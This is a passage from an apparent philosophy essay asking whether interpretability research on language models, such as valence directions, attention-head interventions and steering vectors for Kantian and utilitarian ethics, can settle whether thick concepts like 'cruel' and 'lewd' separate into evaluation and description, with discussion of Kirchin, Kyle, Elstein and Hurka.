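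This may also explain why reversal improved the other ratings. Suppose the price rating is p + m₁ + m₂, where p depends on the price, m₁ is moral information along the direction, and m₂ is equally strong moral information elsewhere. Ablation removes m₁ and leaves p + m₂, which is still distorted. Reversal gives p − m₁ + m₂, which equals p because m₁ and m₂ are equal. The rating is then accurate even though the moral information in m₂ is still present. Likewise, if reversing a valence direction made a model describe cruel acts more accurately, that would not show that the remainder was free of valence.

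The improvement suggests that morality distorted the model's information about price without destroying it. Network B uses its information about pain only when the valence is bad, so reversing the valence would improve its answers about praised acts and worsen its answers about condemned ones by the same amount. Qwen2.5 7B looks more like the network that answered d − v.

These results also weaken an argument that inseparabilists might make. Some models fail to separate morality from grammar or from the price of a watch, though nobody thinks either pair forms one indivisible concept. So if condemnation affected a model's answer about whether a king hurt his captives for pleasure, that alone would not be evidence that cruelty is an indivisible concept. The effect would have to be larger than the effect of condemnation on unrelated questions.

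### The same heads for mockery and bad manners

If a single valence direction matters for so many judgements, a model may use the same mechanisms to evaluate things by different standards. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters by studying attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one.

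The materials were pairs of short phrases that differed in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other. One moral pair contrasted comforting a crying child with mocking the child, and one etiquette pair contrasted greeting the host of a party with avoiding the host. Other pairs concerned prudence, taste or evidence, and some were descriptive pairs about how good or bad a thing is, with no conduct to judge. Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be, and 227 passed.

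The researchers ran each model on the worse version but copied the output of one head from the better version, then measured how far the verdict moved. This is an interchange intervention on a head instead of on a direction. If e is the effect of a head h on a pair i, the share of that head is

$$\mathrm{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}.$$

Effects need to be compared as shares because raw effects are misleading. In an earlier comparison with descriptive pairs, 442 of the 512 heads in one model had significantly larger effects on moral pairs. Almost every head had larger effects on those prompts, which does not show that nearly the whole model specialises in morality.

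For the main test, Liga and colleagues used the ten heads in each model that had looked most specific to morality in the earlier comparison. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by roughly a fifth to a quarter for both moral and non-moral pairs.

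The heads seem to contribute even when there is no conduct to judge. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for pairs about norms. Their share was about a fifth smaller for pairs about things, such as a harvest.

Yet the models did represent which standard applied. After a few examples, they completed "is a matter of" with the right one of five standards 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy, and it did equally well with ten heads chosen at random. So the ten heads contained information about which standard applied, even though their share of the effect hardly depended on it.

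To test whether the models used this information, Liga and colleagues looked for a direction that carries it in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They removed the direction linked to moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and affected other verdicts less or not at all. The category of a judgement is therefore easy to read from these models but makes only a small difference to the verdict, so it clearly meets Harding's criterion for information but only narrowly meets the one for use.

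In a further control, the researchers wrote 23 pairs of cases about the same conduct that differ in who bears the consequences. For example, a driver leaves a child's seatbelt unfastened in one case and their own in the other. The researchers then removed neurons that had seemed to respond specifically to moral content, and the models' verdicts weakened by about the same amount in both kinds of case. The neurons seem to respond more to the harm in a situation than to whether the matter is moral, which shows how easily one can mistake a description for a moral standard.

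A separabilist may take the shared heads as support, since thin evaluation should be common to many thick concepts. Elstein and Hurka, for example, use a single concept of goodness to connect courage with integrity. But an inseparabilist can accept the same result. On Harcourt and Thomas's view, selfish acts are bad in the way that red things are coloured. A model could represent selfishness as an undivided whole, then classify selfish acts as bad using the same heads it uses for rude acts. The experiment compares one standard of evaluation with another, so it can't distinguish between these accounts.

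The finding also applies mainly to verdicts in words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models had to choose between options labelled A and B, only about half were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets of ten.

### Comparing a steering vector with its rival

Researchers usually check a steering vector by comparing it with no steering or with a random vector. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, argue that this isn't enough. A vector for Kantian ethics may increase Kantian reasoning only because it increases ethical reasoning of every kind, which a random vector wouldn't do. Their competing-target test uses a rival as the control:

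1. Run a model on a set of dilemmas, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to apply Kantian deontology, which judges acts by rules. Derive a vector from the differences between the activations.
2. Derive a vector for act utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare they produce, in the same way.
3. Steer the model with each vector on new dilemmas, and score every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applies each theory.
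4. Check whether the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score more than the utilitarian vector does, and vice versa.

If Y_K(**v**) is the Kantian score after steering with **v**, the specificity of the Kantian vector is

$$\mathrm{Spec}(K) = Y_K(\mathbf{v}_K) - Y_K(\mathbf{v}_U).$$

Xu and Sun average this with the corresponding figure for utilitarianism. They set 1/12, about 0.083, as the smallest difference that would be useful.

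The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked in words for a Kantian or utilitarian theory, the models separated the two easily, with specificities between 0.74 and 0.98. No steering vector in the main experiment reached a specificity of 1/12, and the upper limits of the estimates were only 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the model. At the lower steering strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in about a fifth of cases for Llama and OLMo. Nearly all of those answers differed from the unsteered ones, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way.

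To explain this, Xu and Sun split each vector into a part that the two theories share and a part that distinguishes them:

$$\mathbf{v}_K = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_U = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{v}_K+\mathbf{v}_U), \qquad \mathbf{d} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{v}_K-\mathbf{v}_U).$$

This split, like the one into a valence part and a remainder, is always possible. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the distinguishing part **d** makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. In these models that share was 5% to 8%, which corresponds to cosines of 0.90 to 0.84.

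Unlike the study of dilemmas, this one also tests what the two parts do. The shared part **s** points in much the same direction as the effect of a general instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory, and is much less similar to the effect of adding irrelevant text. Steering along **d** at its ordinary strength produced only about a tenth of the separation that the verbal instruction did, no more than steering along a random direction. At higher strengths, it produced between a quarter and two-fifths of that separation before the quality of the answers fell too far, whereas a comparable random direction produced at most an eighth.

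The small remainder has an effect specific to the two theories, while the large shared part mostly represents a general request for ethical theory. A component's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Subtracting valence from the vector for "cruel" might leave a vector almost as long as the original, with most of it unrelated to inflicting pain.

The main experiment used weak steering, with vectors at most half as long as the average change that the instructions produced, so the failure there is less surprising. But even at full and double length, pairs of vectors achieved at most about a sixth of the separation that instructions did. A few narrowly passed the 1/12 margin. Another weakness is that a language model scored the answers, and its scores for how Kantian they were had only weak correlations (0.22 to 0.34) with a second model's. Still, the same vectors passed the test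 with either model's scores.

Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and at double length these did pass the test in all three models. Each vector moved the answers towards its own tone. Optimism and pessimism are close to positive and negative valence, so this result fits the earlier evidence that steering can control the valence of a text. It leaves open whether anyone can control the description in a thick concept as selectively.

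The models distinguished the two theories very well when asked in words, so the failure of the ethical vectors also doesn't show that they can't tell them apart. Xu and Sun think the instruction works through activations at its own words, which a single vector can't summarise. Even when they replaced the state at the prompt's last word, at every layer, with the state from a prompt that requested a theory, they recovered at most a tenth of the separation. A failure to find a usable description at the word "cruel" could have the same cause.

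*Where Paths Split* (2026) reports more success. Its method looks for pairs of directions that distinguish utilitarian from deontological reasoning and adjusts the activations to match the weight a user wants to give each theory. The results needn't conflict, since a model might easily mention duty more often without reasoning any more like a Kantian. According to Xu and Sun, that study evaluates which theory an answer names, whereas their own scoring credits a name only if the answer also applies the theory.

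### Distinct directions with the same effect

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests that vectors can behave similarly even when they are easier to tell apart than the nearly parallel ones Xu and Sun compared. It covers six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a shared space with few dimensions, which the researchers associate with endorsement. When they intervened on the models, the direction for one system could substitute for that of another, though how well this worked depended on the target.

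The linear approximation for small pushes shows how this is possible. If **g** records how sensitive a single answer is to each coordinate, a push **v** changes that answer by about **g** · **v**:

| Sensitivity **g** | Two pushes | Cosine between them | Effects on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (0, 1) | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | 1 and −1 |

The pushes in the first row are at right angles but interchangeable, while those in the second are almost parallel but have opposite effects. The angle between two directions therefore can't show whether they are causally independent. The ethical systems in the ICML study resemble the first row. The second row shows why Xu and Sun had to steer along **d** itself to tell whether such a small difference mattered.

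Two directions can also carry unrelated information and still affect the same answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) comes closest to the design needed to test thick concepts, because it varies two properties independently. Half of its questions ask whether an action is acceptable under a given rule, and half ask whether it is acceptable given its effects on people. In each group, the correct verdict is "acceptable" for half of the questions and "unacceptable" for the rest.

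Shi fitted one probe to the way the question was framed and another to the verdict, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe's scores correlated strongly with its own property, and the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (below 0.04 in absolute value). Shi therefore calls the two directions orthogonal, but orthogonality depends on the cosine between the directions, which is different from the correlation between scores. The design also makes a low correlation likely, because framing and verdict are unrelated in the data and each probe follows its own property closely.

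The steering results are more informative. In one of the models, Shi added or subtracted the framing direction and measured how far the verdict moved. The effect was large (absolute Cohen's d above 1) in three of the four combinations of framing and verdict. This shouldn't have happened if framing and verdict were causally isolated from each other. But it may be reasonable for a model to reach a different verdict when it considers a rule instead of consequences. Rewording the question also moved the verdicts by a similar amount. Framing may influence the verdict without being part of it, and the same is true of description and evaluation.

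Removing either direction had almost no selective effect, so the models could apparently work without them. The framing probe also didn't generalise well. It classified 19 of 32 newly written questions correctly, while a simple keyword search got 24 right. Random guessing would do at least as well as the probe about one time in five. Like Xu and colleagues' ethical probes, it had probably learned a good deal about the wording of the original questions.

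If a researcher adapted this design to "lewd" by crossing approval with whether a performer undressed, two good probes would probably again give uncorrelated scores, simply because the passages had been balanced. To get evidence about separability, the researcher would have to steer the model along the approval direction and then ask it whether the performer undressed.

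## Would a clear result in a network settle the dispute about thick concepts?

If a researcher ran that experiment, and a similar one on "cruel", and got a clear answer, it would be a fact about one network. To draw a conclusion about the concept cruel, we would need a further premise connecting the network to the concept, and the right premise depends on what a concept is. Kirchin leaves that question aside, as he thinks others who write about thick concepts have done. A reviewer of Kirchin's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that this is wise, because the dispute assumes that concepts are the kind of thing that can have parts.

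Margolis and Laurence (2023) write in *Concepts* that philosophers mainly take concepts to be abstract objects, mental representations or abilities. Margolis and Laurence argue that giving these three things different names would not show the disagreement to be verbal, since one could do the same with clearly real disagreements, such as the one between consequentialists and deontologists about what is good. The choice matters for thick concepts because the concept *cruel* might have parts in one of these senses but not in another.

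### Contents, representations and abilities

If concepts are abstract contents, they are what words mean, and two people who understand "cruel" grasp the same concept however their minds represent it. Separabilists would then need the premise that when a network represents a content by separate parts, the content itself has those parts. This is false in general, since a computer can store the same date as one number, the count of days since the start of 1900, or as three numbers for the day, month and year. Christopher Peacocke, who defends a view of concepts as abstract contents, likewise holds that one concept can have different mental representations in different people.

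On some accounts, the content of a concept is just the property it picks out. According to the same review of Kirchin, it then makes no sense to speak of the concept's parts. Inseparabilists would be right about cruel, but for a reason that applies equally to concepts that aren't thick, such as bachelor.

A network could still help by supplying a candidate for the description, such as inflicting pain for its own sake. Philosophers would then have to ask whether "cruel" means that description plus an evaluation. By Peacocke's test, two concepts differ if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. "Cruel acts are cruel" is uninformative, but someone might learn something from "cruel acts are bad because they inflict pain for its own sake". The analysis therefore fails the test, but so would almost any analysis that takes effort to find, which gives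 separabilists a good reason to reject the test. Either way, further experiments on the network won't settle the question, because it is now about meanings.

Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, argue that concepts are mental representations, the components of beliefs and desires. On this view, we need the premise that people represent cruelty with the same structure as the network does. That could well be true, and we would need experiments to find out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) maps representations in language models to patterns of brain activity and concludes that learning to predict text is enough to produce human-like representations.

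But a match of that kind would not establish the premise. Networks A and B from the earlier examples have the same vector for every act, so any map from vectors to brain activity would fit both equally well, even though only A can use its description of praised acts.

Even if a network and a person represent the same thing, a result about the network may not hold for the person. Margolis and Laurence point out that we can sort representations by what they are about or by their form, just as "cat" and the French "chat" share a meaning but not a spelling. A model's state and a person's state might both be about cruelty even though only one of them has separate parts. Margolis and Laurence also argue that a good theory of concepts need not cover every possible mind, just as cell biology need not cover Martian tissue without DNA. A language model might be a similar exception, with separabilism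 true of the model and false of us, or the other way round.

Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, take concepts to be abilities. On this view, someone has the concept cruel if they can tell cruel acts from others and draw the right inferences about them. This makes networks easier to compare with people, because we only need to compare what they can do. But if a system can apply "cruel", and can also apply the description without the evaluation, it doesn't follow that the first ability consists partly of the second, as the premise assumes. For example, most people who can multiply can also add, yet a child who has memorised the times tables can multiply without adding.

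A researcher could support the premise by erasing the description and checking that the model can no longer apply "cruel". But on the ability view, the model's inner workings matter only as evidence of what it can do. If neutral questions already show that it can apply the description to both praised and condemned acts, splitting its vectors adds little evidence.

### If the remainder passes

Suppose the remainder for "cruel" works as a description at either valence, can be swapped without changing the evaluation, and carries over to unfamiliar acts. Separabilists would still have to show that the model uses this remainder when it applies the word "cruel". Imagine a network that represents an act by three numbers: v for valence, d for pain inflicted for its own sake, and k for cruelty. It answers evaluative questions from v and neutral questions from d, and passes every test on both, but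 it answers "was it cruel?" from k alone. This network has a neutral concept of inflicting pain alongside an undivided concept of cruelty. Researchers could discover this by changing v and d while holding k fixed, since the answer about cruelty would stay the same.

If the answer does depend on both parts, and the model applies "cruel" as well as competent speakers do, separabilists have an example of a system that uses the word competently while keeping evaluation and description apart. This would refute the claim that competent use requires fusing the two. It would also weaken Putnam's challenge, because our failure to put the description into words would no longer be much reason to think there isn't one.

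The existence proof would not show that thin concepts come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the view that thin concepts are prior to thick ones from the view that the two depend on each other and neither is prior. A network that learned "good", "cruel" and the neutral description together might be consistent with either view.

Even if a network passed the test, that would not show that evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel". Väyrynen and others who think the evaluation comes from how people use the word would also expect the description to stand alone. Part of their evidence is that people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" avoid even "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither sentence implies that she is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle explains this while keeping evaluation in the meaning. On this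 account, "isn't chaste" suggests "unchaste", and someone who believes that nothing can be chaste would not treat it as an open question whether Isolde is. A network that passed would be compatible with both accounts.

Inseparabilists could reply that a unified concept may be realised by separate parts, just as a computer stores a date as three numbers. This reply seems decisive against a separabilist who takes concepts to be abstract contents. It is much weaker if concepts are mental representations, because then the parts of the representation are parts of the concept. An inseparabilist could point out that neurons are also parts of whatever realises a concept, and nobody counts them as conceptual components. But a neuron need not represent anything that a thinker can use on its own, whereas the remainder in this case does.

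Inseparabilists could also object that the model learned its description from people who condemn cruelty, so it is not McDowell's outsider. This is a good reply to separabilists who accept Descriptive Equivalence, but it hardly affects Elstein and Hurka, who don't expect an outsider to succeed.

One could still reply that the model doesn't grasp the concept cruel at all. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a common requirement for having a concept, which is that applying it correctly must differ from merely seeming to. When researchers steered the language model Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, it wrongly described its own physical form as the bridge. The paper cites an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection, which gives a model's internal states functions they can fail to perform. If so, a model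 can be wrong about what is cruel, and it meets this requirement.

That answer helps separabilists who think that evaluating an act means having a belief about it. It helps non-cognitivists such as Hare and Blackburn much less, because a model may represent disapproval without disapproving of anything. In a *Mind* review of Simon Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation*, Kyle notes that one can say "Liz approves of Tom" and add "but I'm indifferent". The question "does the chronicler approve?" likewise tests only whether the model can identify someone else's approval. A network that passed might therefore have separated a description from information about an attitude, which non-cognitivists and their critics already agree is possible. This reply is the best of the three against non-cognitivist separabilism.

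Inseparabilists who dismiss a successful split because the model has no concept of cruelty can't then treat a failed split as evidence for their own view. If the model lacks the concept, the way its activations mix valence and pain is not evidence about that concept either.

### If the remainder fails

If the model uses "cruel" competently, a failure would give inseparabilists their own existence proof that a system can do so without a separate description. But the example of the date now helps separabilists, because the content of "cruel" might have parts that this network doesn't store separately.

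A network may also fail to store the description separately for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose that 48 of 100 training passages condemn someone for inflicting pain for its own sake, another 48 describe no such pain and approve of what happened, and only four break the pattern. A network that stores valence alone can correctly answer whether someone inflicted such pain in 96 of the passages. Storing the description separately would correct the other four answers. If the same capacity could correct five answers to some other question, the network would get more answers right by leaving the description out.

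A network could fail to separate any two properties that are as closely correlated as valence and pain. Before attributing the failure to the concept, a researcher should try a larger network and a more balanced set of passages. If either change lets the network separate valence from pain, the first network's failure was due to its size or its training data.

A more radical possibility is that the network has no concepts at all. Margolis and Laurence consider a mind in which the thoughts that birds fly and that birds eat share no component, and they are inclined to say that it would have thoughts but no concepts. They could say the same about a model if its state for "the king was cruel" shared no component with its state for "the joke was cruel". In that case, a failure to split either state would be no evidence that cruel is an undivided concept.

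Even when none of this applies, some separabilists expect subtraction to fail in certain ways. Elstein and Hurka don't expect the remainder for "cruel" to pick out all and only the cruel acts. Their analysis of "courageous" predicts a further failure, because a single valence direction may well carry the evaluations of both the act and its goal. Subtracting that direction would then remove information about the goal along with the approval of the act.

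Other failures would still count against separabilists. On their account, we should be able to tell whether a performance involved sexual display before deciding whether it was lewd. If a model trained on balanced passages could not identify sexual display when the valence changed, but could separate equally correlated non-evaluative properties, that would be evidence against their account as a description of how that model works.

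For courage, the model should also be able to evaluate the goal separately from the act. A suitable test case would be a man who risks his life robbing a pharmacy to get medicine for a sick child. The model should be able to rate his goal as good and the robbery as wrong, and to determine whether he might have been killed. If it could do neither, the role of evaluation in fixing what "courageous" applies to would not explain the failure.

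Kyle's expansion view makes different predictions. If the rest of a thick concept is only a modifier, he could accept that the remainder for "courageous" does not work as a separate description. His view would face a bigger problem if a model could use "despite risk" to modify only "true to a good cause", and not "kind" or "honest". A failure would count most against separabilists who accept Descriptive Equivalence, because they cannot explain it by saying that evaluation helps fix the extension.

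### Kirchin's challenge to the valence axis

Everything so far assumes that the valence part contains the evaluation. Kirchin would reject this assumption before anyone ran a test, because he thinks that evaluation involves more than being for or against something. He calls his position the liberal view of evaluation. On the rival conservative view, a concept is evaluative only if every use of it expresses a positive or negative stance.

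One of Kirchin's reasons is that people can use the same thick concept for opposite purposes. The danger of a cliff edge is usually a reason to keep away, but sometimes a reason to go there. A reader can praise a ghost story as macabre, complain that a children's book is macabre, or use the word simply to say what kind of story it is. Kirchin thinks all these uses involve one concept. He thinks even the last is an evaluation, because our grasp of "macabre" comes from the whole range of its uses, including those that praise and blame.

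Suppose that the activation vectors for "macabre" have a valence of 2 in admiring reviews, −2 in hostile ones and 0 in neutral ones, and that the remainder is always the same. The average valence is zero, so a researcher might conclude that macabre is a purely descriptive concept. Kirchin would say that most of the evaluation is in the remainder, which would undermine the split.

A pass would then be hard to interpret. If the remainder works equally well in all three kinds of review, separabilists will say they have isolated the description, but we should expect the same result if macabre is an undivided thick concept that people can use to praise, to blame or to do neither. The result supports separabilism only if we already agree that whatever survives a change of valence is not evaluative.

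Kirchin also doubts that removing approval and disapproval leaves a neutral description. In his example, someone kindly gives up a seat on a bus because an old lady needs it. Without our approval, the claim that she needed the seat remains. He suggests that a person needs something if something serious and unwanted would happen without it, and "serious" looks evaluative too. He makes a similar complaint about Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "distributively just", which leaves open the properties that make a distribution good. A follower of John Rawls might specify them by saying that people must choose the distribution without knowing their own place in it. But people need to be ignorant only of the relevant facts about themselves, and Kirchin counts "relevant" as evaluative.

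Separabilists can question whether neutral uses of "macabre" are evaluations. In *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, Kyle gives the counterexample of an estate agent who lists a house's vaulted ceilings because some buyers will love them and others won't. The agent relies on knowing how people react, but isn't evaluating the ceilings. The Notre Dame review of Kirchin raises a similar problem: anyone who understands the word "sieve" knows that you deserve blame for bringing one when someone needs a bucket, yet the word isn't normally evaluative. Kirchin replies to such worries that no definition separates evaluative concepts from the rest, and that people have to judge by how often and how significantly a concept is used to praise or blame. That is reasonable for borderline cases, but it does little to explain why "macabre" should count as evaluative and "vaulted ceilings" should not.

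Kyle also argues that separabilists can accept the liberal view. "Good liar" plainly has "good" as a part, but we can use it to praise a spy or to criticise a husband. "Good wagon wheel" may express no attitude if nobody needs a wagon wheel. A concept built from a thin evaluation and a description can therefore be positive, negative or neutral in use, so the flexibility of "macabre" doesn't show that it lacks parts. This seems right. Kirchin does little to rule it out, and he says that he has no knock-down argument against separabilism.

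But Kyle's answer doesn't justify using a single valence axis. When someone criticises a husband as a good liar, the overall attitude is negative, although "good" is one of the components. A direction estimated from approving and disapproving passages would probably reflect the criticism but not that component. Separabilists who accept Kyle's answer should therefore look for the thin concept separately from the attitude the whole passage conveys.

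Researchers could remove several evaluative directions instead of one. If Kirchin is right that there is no sharp line between evaluation and description, it may never be clear when they have removed enough. They can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing descriptions that are clearly not evaluative. "She took off her clothes in front of an audience" contains no words like "need", "serious" or "relevant", so a test on "lewd" is less exposed to Kirchin's challenge than a test on "kind". A test on "macabre" would be much harder to design because, as Kirchin notes, the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the word mainly by synonyms such as "grim" and "repulsive".
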